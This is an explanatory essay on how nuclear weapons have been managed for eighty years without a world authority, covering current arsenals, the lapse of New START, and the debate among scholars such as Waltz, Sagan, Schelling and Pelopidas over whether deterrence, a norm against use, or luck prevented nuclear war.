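# What eighty years of nuclear weapons show about managing catastrophic technology without a world authority

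## Eight decades of nuclear weapons without a world authority

Nuclear weapons are bombs and missile warheads that get their explosive energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. No state has exploded one in war since. Nine states now hold about 12,000, and no world authority has ever had the power to disarm these states or keep them from firing. The United Nations Security Council comes closest in principle, because it can order sanctions and military action. But any of its five permanent members can veto those measures, and all five have nuclear weapons.

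A *central authority* would be a single body able to prevent any state or group from making or using a catastrophic technology. The world has relied instead on *decentralized management*, in which several powers contain a danger through their own choices, threats and agreements, with no enforcer above them. The question is whether the nuclear case shows that rival powers can contain a catastrophic technology this way, and what risk per century they run while doing so. The risk is harder to determine, because eighty years without a nuclear war is consistent with either a low risk or a high risk and good luck.

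### From one nuclear power to nine

In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020), the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that estimates of the deaths differ by a factor of about two. In a longer article, reposted by the history site Bunk, he traces a low figure of 110,000 to counts from the 1940s and a high figure of 210,000 to a re-estimation in 1977, and he finds no simple way to choose between them.

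The American monopoly lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, bringing the total to five states in nineteen years. Only three more have tested in the sixty-two years since: India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel, the ninth holder, does not publicly acknowledge having the bomb, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists no test for it.

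Between the Chinese and Indian tests, governments negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 191 states have joined. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, according to CVCE's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1 July 1968)*. These five agree not to help others get nuclear weapons and commit to disarmament. All other members agree not to make or seek nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Scholars dispute how much of the slowdown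 in proliferation the treaty caused. Its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed outcome.

The number of nuclear states grew slowly, but the number of weapons rose steeply to a peak of about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The total has since fallen by more than four fifths. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the great majority of the cuts came in the 1990s, right after the Cold War, although government officials often credit current or recent arms control agreements for the reductions.

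### Present arsenals

In January 2026 the nine nuclear-armed states held an estimated 12,187 warheads. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use; the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), about 4,012 of the usable warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, ready for launch at short notice, and nearly all of those belonged to Russia and the United States.

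| State | First test | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | none listed | 90 | 90 |

These figures are Kristensen and Korda's estimates of closely guarded secrets, and some are much more reliable than others. The American estimate starts from an official figure of 3,748 warheads in September 2023, while the Israeli one is inferred from plutonium production, delivery vehicles and intelligence estimates.

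The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025, though part of that increase reflects a revised estimate of Russia's forces. The overall inventory still shrank, but only because Russia and the United States kept dismantling old weapons, and SIPRI expects it to start growing again in the coming years. China is expanding its arsenal fastest. The US Defense Department projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of the current stockpile of either Russia or the United States.

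### The end of binding limits

For most of the period since 1972, the two largest nuclear powers have accepted some legal limit on their long-range forces. The last treaty to set such limits was the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, signed in 2010. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on up to 700 missiles and heavy bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers, deployed or not. Each could also inspect the other's bases at short notice, and the two exchanged data regularly.

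Inspections under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. The United States and Russia halted them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. American officials saw no sign of a large buildup beyond those limits, but without inspections they could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

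New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its limits informally for one more year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally answered, and that Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty on the day it expired. A few days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. The press also reported a six-month understanding between the two sides. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, doubt that such an informal understanding means much without agreed definitions or verification.

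How unusual the present situation is depends on what is counted. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) described the coming lapse as the first time since the early 1970s with neither binding limits in force nor another agreement under negotiation. Lewis reaches a similar date by including the 1972 treaty on missile defences. If that treaty is excluded, there was an earlier gap, because the first limits on offensive weapons expired and their successor was never ratified.

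Most recently, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, the first three-way meeting of the leaders with the largest arsenals. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their agreement. Three of its four points deal with UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

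The declaration contains no limits and no timetable. Putin acknowledged afterwards that it would not force anyone to comply, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed its sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five NPT nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who heads the association, writes in the editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same five have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He calls the new statement useful but far from enough.

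### Deterrence and its weak points

With no world authority to protect them, nuclear states rely mainly on *deterrence*, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. Enough weapons must therefore be able to survive a surprise attack to retaliate. If one side could destroy the other's whole arsenal in a single strike, both sides would have a reason to strike early in a crisis, the stronger to win and the weaker to use its weapons before losing them.

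A *second-strike capability*, meaning forces that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, removes that reason. Missile submarines are the standard example because they are so hard to find. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, Britain has one such submarine at sea at any given time, with about 40 warheads aboard. An enemy that destroyed every base in Britain would still face those warheads, which is why a state with a few hundred warheads can hope to deter one with several thousand.

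Missiles in silos are easy to locate, so one way to protect them from an attack is *launch on warning*, which means firing them after sensors detect incoming missiles but before those missiles land. Kristensen and Korda describe the version that the US Defense Department believes China is building. Infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars then probably provide a second, independent check. Russia and the United States also require confirmation from two different kinds of sensor before they authorize retaliation. Since a missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, leaders have only minutes to decide. That leaves them vulnerable to a *false alarm*, in which a warning system reports an attack that is not happening. Unlike a government confident that its submarines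 will survive, one that depends on its silos cannot wait to see whether anything explodes and has to decide based on sensor data.

Historians call some of these episodes *near misses*, meaning events that could have led to nuclear use if one or a few more things had gone differently. The definition is hard to apply because it requires a judgement about what did not happen. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and that both governments then acted to avoid escalation. Observers can disagree in good faith about whether this was a near miss, because the answer depends on how many more steps stood between those strikes and a nuclear one.

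Deterrence applies between states that already have the bomb. *Nonproliferation* is the effort to stop more states from acquiring it, and its routine instrument is *safeguards*. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check a state's accounts of its nuclear material against what they find on site, so that a government diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons risks discovery. The agency can report a violation but has no force of its own with which to end it. A *security guarantee* works on motive instead: a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally, which then has less need of its own bomb. The United States backs its promise to NATO with some 100 to 120 bombs that it keeps at air bases in Europe. The violent alternative is *preventive war*, which a state begins in order to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. (A pre-emptive strike is a different thing, an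 answer to an attack believed imminent.)

### From a yearly risk to a chance per century

"Nuclear war" covers events of very different sizes, so a probability means little until the event is defined. *Nuclear use* is the broadest category and includes a single warhead exploded over a battlefield. Recent forecasting studies set the threshold for a *nuclear catastrophe* at 10 million deaths from nuclear use, roughly fifty to ninety times the combined toll of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, depending on which count one accepts. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Ten million deaths would be about one in eight hundred people now alive, so a nuclear catastrophe could fall far short of an existential one.

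For any of these events one can ask about the *hazard rate*: the chance per year that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call this *h*. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *h*. Because each year's rate already assumes survival up to that point, the yearly chances of survival multiply, and with a constant rate the chance of getting through a hundred years is (1 − *h*)^100. The chance that the event happens at least once in the century is whatever remains:

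P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^100

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of a century without it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. A government could reasonably ignore that risk in any single year, but over a long lifetime the event is more likely than not to happen.

The constant rate is a simplification, because the danger is surely higher in a year of acute crisis than in a quiet one. An exact calculation would multiply together the separate survival chances for each year. The formula also requires a value for *h*, and published estimates of *h* for nuclear war vary widely.

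### Four readings of the record

People draw four different lessons from these eighty years. Some say restraint kept the weapons from being used, because leaders understood what retaliation would mean and were held back by deterrence, treaties and habits of caution. Others say it was luck, and that on several occasions war was avoided for reasons nobody had planned or controlled. Advocates of a world authority, whose position goes back to the American Baruch Plan of 1946, argue that any yearly risk adds up if rival states keep the bomb long enough, so only a body above them could make the world safe. Still others say a few great powers ran the system by policing their allies and denying the bomb to others, which would make the period much less decentralized than it looks.

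Some of the disagreement is about history, such as how close the near misses came to catastrophe and why so few states built the bomb. Some is about whether a central authority would have been better, since establishing one might have required a war. There is also disagreement about how much survivors can conclude from having survived. The answer is not obvious because of the *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some histories leave fewer observers, or none, to study them. If the Cold War had ended in human extinction, nobody would be around to count the failures.

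## The case that deterrence and restraint worked

In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow wrote in the New York Times that thermonuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. They built tens of thousands more warheads instead, and the war did not happen. Schelling (2005) recalled in his Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that nobody had seemed to find the prediction extravagant.

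People who think decentralized management succeeded offer two explanations for Snow's mistake, and either could be true without the other. The first is that leaders feared retaliation. The second is that they came to treat nuclear weapons as off limits, even against enemies who could not strike back.

### Waltz's argument from cost

The American international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz made the boldest case for deterrence in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argues that because there is no authority above states, each state has to provide for its own security, so peace depends on whether the available weapons make an attack look worthwhile.

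Conventional weapons often let leaders gamble on war. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although each thought the two sides were about equally strong. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States hoping to seize resources, hold a defensive line for a year or two and then get a compromise peace. Leaders who gamble like this expect to survive even if they lose, which they cannot expect against a nuclear-armed enemy. Waltz concludes that a government can sensibly start a conventional war if it thinks success is probable, but can sensibly attack a nuclear power only if success is assured.

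Simple arithmetic, which is not in Waltz, shows why. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* from a successful attack and lose *L* if the victim retaliated, and the chance of retaliation is *r*. On average, the attacker comes out ahead only if *G* is greater than *r* × *L*. If *G* is a border province and *L* is ten cities, the expected loss can exceed the gain even when *r* is quite small. This helps answer the old objection that a country already in ruins gains nothing by retaliating, so an attacker might count on it to hold back. Waltz replies that the attacker would have to be sure of this and could not be.

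Waltz also thinks that predicting the damage from a nuclear war takes little skill. Predicting the course of a conventional war means judging armies, allies and morale, which leaders often do badly. In a nuclear war, a country could lose at least as many cities as its enemy can deliver warheads, and an error of a few hardly matters. He concludes that leaders need not be wise, or even especially rational, as long as they dislike catastrophic risks. He cites two rulers whom many Westerners considered irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come, and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya accepted mediation after an exchange of raids with Egypt in 1977.

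Waltz believes that nuclear weapons would almost surely have deterred even Hitler in the 1930s. The harder case is 1945, when Hitler had nothing left to lose. Waltz answers that no country would push a nuclear-armed enemy to that point, and that a beaten dictator's subordinates may ignore his orders. Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare early in 1945, but no one obeyed.

Finally, Waltz thinks even a small arsenal can meet his three conditions for deterrence: part of the force must appear able to survive an attack, the force must not have to fire early on what may be a false alarm, and nobody must be able to set it off by accident or without authority. His reason is that warheads are light and easy to hide. A poor state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its enemies imagine more. To disarm it, an attacker would have to find every warhead and be certain it had. In 1962 the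 US Tactical Air Command promised that it could destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee the rest. If a few warheads are enough to deter an attack, a state has no military reason to match a rival's thousands.

Waltz concluded from this that the slow spread of nuclear weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared". He did not want the United States to promote it, and he thought rapid spread might be dangerous because new owners need time to learn caution. He accepted that a small state might fire a weapon in desperation, but he expected the damage to stay regional.

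Waltz attributed the peace between the great powers both to nuclear weapons and to the division of power between two states, each with only one serious rival to watch. That division ended with the Soviet collapse in 1991, and no great-power war followed, which fits the view that the weapons mattered more. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, had already called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace".

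Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their joint book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, replied that more nuclear states would make the world less stable. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Waltz's own conditions also weaken his case, because any state that plans to launch on warning fails the second.

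### The long peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period "the long peace". In a 1986 article quoted by International Policy Digest, he wrote that the Cold War had produced the longest stretch of stability among the great powers in the twentieth century. He acknowledged, in a passage reproduced by E-International Relations, that "peace" was an odd word for decades full of limited wars, revolutions and ethnic killing. He meant that the great powers had not fought one another. That has now been true for eighty-one years, provided China is not counted as a great power in the early 1950s, when Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea. Eighty-one years is nearly twice as long as the gap between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War.

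Gaddis thought nuclear weapons had removed the optimism about quick victory with which so many wars begin. He also credited reconnaissance satellites, which let each superpower see what the other was deploying and so made a surprise attack harder to prepare, and the unwritten rules that the two sides kept to: they stayed out of each other's spheres of influence, avoided direct combat between their own forces and treated nuclear weapons as a last resort. No treaty contained these rules and nobody could enforce them. If Gaddis is right, the rivals deterred each other and also learned to manage the danger together.

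### A norm against use

Schelling was most interested in the unwritten rule that set nuclear weapons apart from other weapons. He called it a convention, meaning a rule people follow as if they had agreed to it. By about 1960, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, yet governments did not treat these small weapons as ordinary munitions. Schelling thought there was good reason not to, because the line between nuclear and conventional is easy to see, whereas governments would argue over a limit set at a particular yield and then build slightly larger bombs.

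The convention against using nuclear weapons developed even though some of the leaders it restrained opposed it. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues they had to "remove the taboo" on nuclear weapons. Two years later President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. But in 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and noted that no nation had used one in nineteen years. Schelling took this to mean that each year of restraint had added to a record that the next president would be reluctant to break.

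Schelling found the same convention in Europe. Through the 1960s the Soviet Union officially denied that a war there could stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft for dropping conventional bombs. The money would have been wasted if Soviet leaders had believed their own doctrine. NATO was also building up its conventional forces, and Schelling considered the two build-ups a form of arms control, though neither side acknowledged it.

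Deterrence and a norm can both explain why a weapon goes unused. Deterrence depends on what the enemy would do in return, while a norm depends on what leaders consider acceptable or think others will condemn. The obvious way to separate them is to look at wars against countries that could not retaliate. Nuclear states have fought many of these and have accepted stalemate or defeat rather than use the bomb, as the United States did in Korea and Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Schelling points out that all the cases he discusses are wars against countries that could not retaliate. He attributes American and Soviet restraint towards each other to the prospect of retaliation.

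North Korea and North Vietnam are imperfect tests of the taboo because both had nuclear-armed backers. Nuclear weapons are also of limited use against guerrillas scattered through jungle or mountains. And a leader may hold back out of self-interest rather than revulsion, because breaking the tradition would free other states to use their own weapons later. Better evidence comes from officials who wanted to use the weapons and found the norm in their way. Dulles is a good witness because he was one of these officials and had no wish to exaggerate the taboo's strength.

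In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls deterrence an "either wrong or incomplete" explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons, though she allows that luck played a part. Her book of the same title compares four occasions on which American leaders considered using them: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. There was no taboo in 1945. In Korea, on her account, public and allied revulsion was mainly a political cost that leaders had to weigh. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead with Truman against using the bomb. The inhibition was stronger in Vietnam, and by 1991 leaders largely took it for granted. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), Tannenwald writes that even battlefield use had become "practically unthinkable". She attributes the change to the worldwide anti-nuclear movement, Cold War power politics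 and the efforts of states without the bomb to discredit it.

Schelling is less confident about the Gulf War. Iraq had chemical weapons but did not use them on American troops. He thinks that if it had, with devastating effect, the president would have been strongly tempted to reply with battlefield nuclear weapons, which American forces had trained to use. On that view, the war provides little evidence of how strong the taboo against using nuclear weapons was, because the president never faced that temptation.

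### Survey evidence against a strong taboo

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the strength of the nuclear taboo among Americans in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Respondents read a story about a terrorist nuclear laboratory, and the odds that a nuclear or a conventional strike would destroy it varied between versions. When the odds were equal, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. The researchers concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear use and cared mostly about whether the strike would work.

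In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described to American survey respondents a ground war in Iran and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would save 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of the strike, even in a version where it killed two million civilians.

These results are serious evidence against the idea that most people find nuclear use unthinkable. They are weaker evidence about presidents, who would have to give the order and live with the consequences, and whose advisers know the history. Still, voters might not stop a president who wanted to use the bomb. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of this research in the journal International Organization, accepts that norms seem to play a limited role in public attitudes but objects to sorting every motive as either "rationalist" or "normative". In *Atomic Aversion*, for example, many of the people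 who opposed a nuclear strike were worried about setting a precedent for other countries. Their worry is a calculation about consequences, but it makes sense only if there is a tradition worth protecting.

### Statistical tests

If deterrence works, pairs of nuclear-armed states should fight fewer wars than comparable pairs without the bomb. *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of Regional Conflict in the Middle East*, a 1991 study supporting Waltz's position, reports that major interstate war disappeared from every region that nuclear weapons reached. Robert Rauchhaus tried to measure the effect in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009). He used yearly data on pairs of states from 1885 to 2000 and controlled for factors such as distance, alliances and relative power. He found that two nuclear-armed states were far less likely to go to war with each other, but more likely to have disputes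 that stopped short of war. War was more likely when only one of the two had the bomb.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged this in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They noted that the earlier work implied pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. No plausible theory needs an effect that large. Such estimates can arise when one category in a sample contains no wars, because an ordinary regression can then keep improving its fit by making the effect larger. Using methods they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found no statistically significant difference between nuclear pairs and others in either war or lesser conflicts. Pairs with only one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, but not more war. They thought the extra conflict probably arose because states expand their interests after getting the bomb.

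Their result does not show that deterrence fails. Nine nuclear states make only 36 pairs, and most of those, such as Britain and India, have no quarrel that would lead to war anyway. With so few real tests, a large effect could easily go undetected. How a single case is classified can also matter a great deal. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and that fighting counts as a war under some definitions and a large skirmish under others. Waltz's argument therefore rests mostly on its logic and on the history of particular crises.

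### Mueller's objection

John Mueller agrees that the peace was solid but doubts that nuclear weapons did much to keep it. He argues in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the victors of 1945 had no reason to want another world war after the last one had killed some 50 million people. The United States and the Soviet Union were each dominant in their own sphere and fairly content with what they had. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over head-on conquest. Both sides also believed that a small war could grow into a huge one, and Mueller thinks this was frightening enough without the bomb. He writes that a jump from the fiftieth floor is more terrifying to think about than one from the fifth, but that someone who finds life even minimally satisfying will not make either.

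His example is American industry. During the war the United States sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 trucks, nearly 2,000 locomotives and half a pound of food per Soviet soldier per day, while fighting two major enemies. Stalin knew what that economy could produce. Even if his army had overrun Western Europe, he could not have stopped the Americans from mobilizing behind an ocean and coming back. By contrast, America's vast lead in atomic weapons did not stop Stalin from at least acquiescing in North Korea's attack on the South in 1950.

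Mueller also sees a trend away from war that began long before nuclear weapons. The Netherlands gave up competing for great-power status in 1713 and Sweden in 1721. France and Germany gave up their rivalry after 1945. Apart from minor exceptions, he found no wars among the 48 richest countries between 1945 and 1988. Mueller (2020) still attributes the decline in war to a growing aversion to it, rather than to American power.

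If he is right, the nuclear record is weaker evidence of successful management. Rivals who do not want to fight can manage a dangerous weapon without much skill, and their success would be a poor guide to what happens when one of them does want to fight. But his argument covers only wars that leaders choose. A leader content with the status quo could still have ordered a launch because of a faulty radar reading. He also concedes that the bomb might restrain a reckless leader like Hitler, so even on his account the weapons offer some protection.

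Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a problem for Mueller's argument, because it showed that a major power would still choose a large war in Europe. Deterrence may explain why Russia and NATO did not fight each other directly. Russia did not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, which has none. That is consistent with the taboo, although fear of NATO's response could also explain it.

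### What should be true if this reading is right

If Waltz is right, leaders in a nuclear crisis become more cautious as war gets closer. The archives should show them looking for ways out, accepting embarrassing compromises and keeping control of their forces. New nuclear states should behave much like the old ones, and even a small arsenal should deter attacks that threaten its owner's survival. Close study of near misses should show that several safeguards remained. Waltz's argument would be much weaker if peace had repeatedly depended on a subordinate's disobedience, a lucky delay or one mistake cancelling out another.

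If there is a nuclear taboo, leaders should also reject nuclear use against states that cannot retaliate, even when their generals think it would work, and their private reasons should not be purely military. They should consider nuclear use less often over time. The hardest test would be a nuclear state facing disastrous defeat by a non-nuclear enemy that had no powerful protector and presented a suitable target. If that state used a nuclear weapon and other governments soon treated it as they had before, the norm would have been much weaker than Schelling and Tannenwald believed.

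## The case that survival owed much to luck

Waltz's argument concerns what governments would choose to do. But crews, technicians and staff officers guard the weapons, watch the radar screens and pass on the orders, so a war could start with something no leader chose. Sagan builds his reply to Waltz on this point. Pessimists about proliferation start from the fact that military organizations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons. As Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* explains, they do not need to think that statesmen are irrational.

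### Two theories of accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to test two theories of how organizations handle dangerous technology.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Mishaps rarely spread in a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, and engineers know what to watch at a dam because it is fairly simple, though tightly coupled. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident that nobody anticipated, however careful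 the staff. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

Adding safeguards may not solve the problem. Suppose two alarms each fail once in 100 emergencies. If they fail independently, both will fail only once in 10,000 emergencies. But if a power cut or a shared design error also disables both once in 1,000 emergencies, the pair fails about eleven times as often as the designers expect. Sagan's paper *Limits of safety* calls such failures hidden common-mode failures and argues that adding backup devices to a complex organization often produces them.

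A safeguard can also create danger. In 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted after a metal plate added as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant. Sagan found a similar danger in the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near Thule so that its crew could report whether the base was under attack if the early-warning radar there went silent. If the plane had hit the radar station instead, the crash might have produced the same signs as an attack.

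*High reliability theory* is more hopeful. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where very dangerous work goes wrong surprisingly rarely. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training and staff with the authority to act on the spot. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds the study of past near misses and the rehearsal of imagined failures, but leaves open whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality". Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that the theory's conclusions apply well to complex, high-risk systems. One reason for doubt is that nobody has practised on a real nuclear attack the way carrier crews practise on thousands of real landings.

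The American record seemed to support the hopeful theory, since no American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a series of close calls behind that record. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a test missile on a schedule set before the crisis, while other missiles at the base carried nuclear warheads. Soviet observers might have mistaken the test for an attack. In Montana, officers hurrying new missiles into service gave themselves the ability to launch them independently. In both places, the danger came from people doing their jobs energetically.

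### Why armed forces learn slowly from close calls

*Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes near misses as early warnings that reveal an organization's weaknesses without doing much harm. Bennett writes in *Historical Case Study* that airlines and anaesthetists have made good use of them because they have enough incidents to study and few people in those fields try to cause disasters.

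Nuclear forces have far fewer incidents, and strong reasons to hide them. An officer who reports a mistake may damage his own career and his unit's reputation. Investigators can blame the operator and leave the system unchanged, which suits its designers. Secrecy also keeps one command from learning what went wrong in another. Bennett adds that top leaders may never hear of a near accident, and that the operators who nearly caused one may not know it.

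Sagan also describes a more ordinary failing that organization theorists call goal displacement. People concentrate on a target they can measure, such as the number of missiles ready to fire, and lose sight of its purpose. A unit that meets its readiness target by bending a safety rule will look successful until something goes wrong.

### Sagan's case against Waltz

In his half of his book with Waltz, Sagan applies this reasoning to new nuclear states. Waltz's conditions are that a state's forces can survive an attack and that its weapons are not used by accident or without authorization. Sagan adds that a state must not start a preventive war while it is ahead. Waltz expects states to meet all three conditions because it is in their interest, but Sagan replies that a military, or one branch of it, has interests of its own.

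Sagan argues that military officers are more easily persuaded than civilians to favor preventive war. He says they are trained to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, prefer plans that let them strike first, and regard the post-war settlement as the politicians' job. Waltz thinks a preventive attack would be unattractive because the attacker would have to strike repeatedly or occupy the country to stop it from restarting its nuclear program.

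Sagan expects military habits to leave nuclear weapons exposed to a first strike unless civilians intervene. He also expects new nuclear states to run greater risks of accidents than the United States did. He treats the American case as a hard test of his theory because the US military is professional and under firm civilian control. If these problems appeared even there, they should be worse where officers run the government or where a weak government promotes officers for loyalty.

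Sagan compared the superpowers' experience to "walking across thin ice." He argued that two states doing it once does not mean that others can, or that the same two can keep doing it. He wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newest nuclear states, with small arsenals, weapon components stored apart from the missiles and aircraft, and civilians in charge of the warheads. He was wary of sharing too much safety technology because a government that felt safer might keep more weapons ready to fire.

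The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* reports that he expected deterrence in South Asia to break down eventually. That has not happened so far. India and Pakistan have since fought without using nuclear weapons, most recently in May 2025. This counts somewhat in Waltz's favour, but the prediction had no date and could still come true.

### Pelopidas's definition of luck

High reliability theorists can accept every incident Sagan found and still say that the safeguards worked, because none of the incidents ended in a nuclear explosion. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas wants a definition of luck that can settle such disputes. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he observes that political and military leaders have long acknowledged luck's role in avoiding nuclear explosions, while scholars have failed to account for it. By his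 definition, luck is involved when something other than control practices prevents an unwanted explosion, or when the failure of those practices prevents it.

Suppose a commander orders a launch in error and a broken radio stops the order from arriving. This prevents a war, but only because the command system failed. A second officer's refusal to confirm the order would be control if the rules required him to refuse, but if he broke the rules by refusing, Pelopidas would call it luck, even if the officer showed excellent judgement.

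Pelopidas thinks people routinely conclude that deterrence and crisis management must have worked because no bomb went off. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he traces this overconfidence to failures to learn from past crises and finds an acute form of it in France. He also challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a summary of his later research project, reports that the lessons about technical failures and broken protocols have still not been learned.

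Nukewatch's *The reason we haven’t had nuclear disasters isn’t careful planning. It’s luck* argues that relying on nuclear weapons for another fifty years would be betting on continued luck rather than trying to repeat a past success at controlling them.

Luck and deterrence could both have mattered, even in the same crisis. Fear of retaliation might make two leaders look for a way out, and luck might keep a subordinate from starting a war before they find one. Knopf (2024), in *Psychological and Societal Sources of Nuclear Peace*, lists deterrence, the bomb's limited usefulness in battle, the taboo against using it, and luck as rival explanations and dismisses none of them.

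### What the participants said later

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, reportedly said soon afterwards that crisis management had replaced strategy. He later learned that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for battlefield weapons during the crisis, which the Americans planning an invasion had not known. By 2003 his view had changed. In Errol Morris's documentary *The Fog of War*, released that year, he said "It was luck that prevented nuclear war" and stressed that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all rational.

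Others who ran the system came to similar conclusions. William Perry, a later defence secretary, credited good luck as much as good management. General George Lee Butler, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces in the early 1990s, credited skill, luck and divine intervention, and suspected that divine intervention had contributed most.

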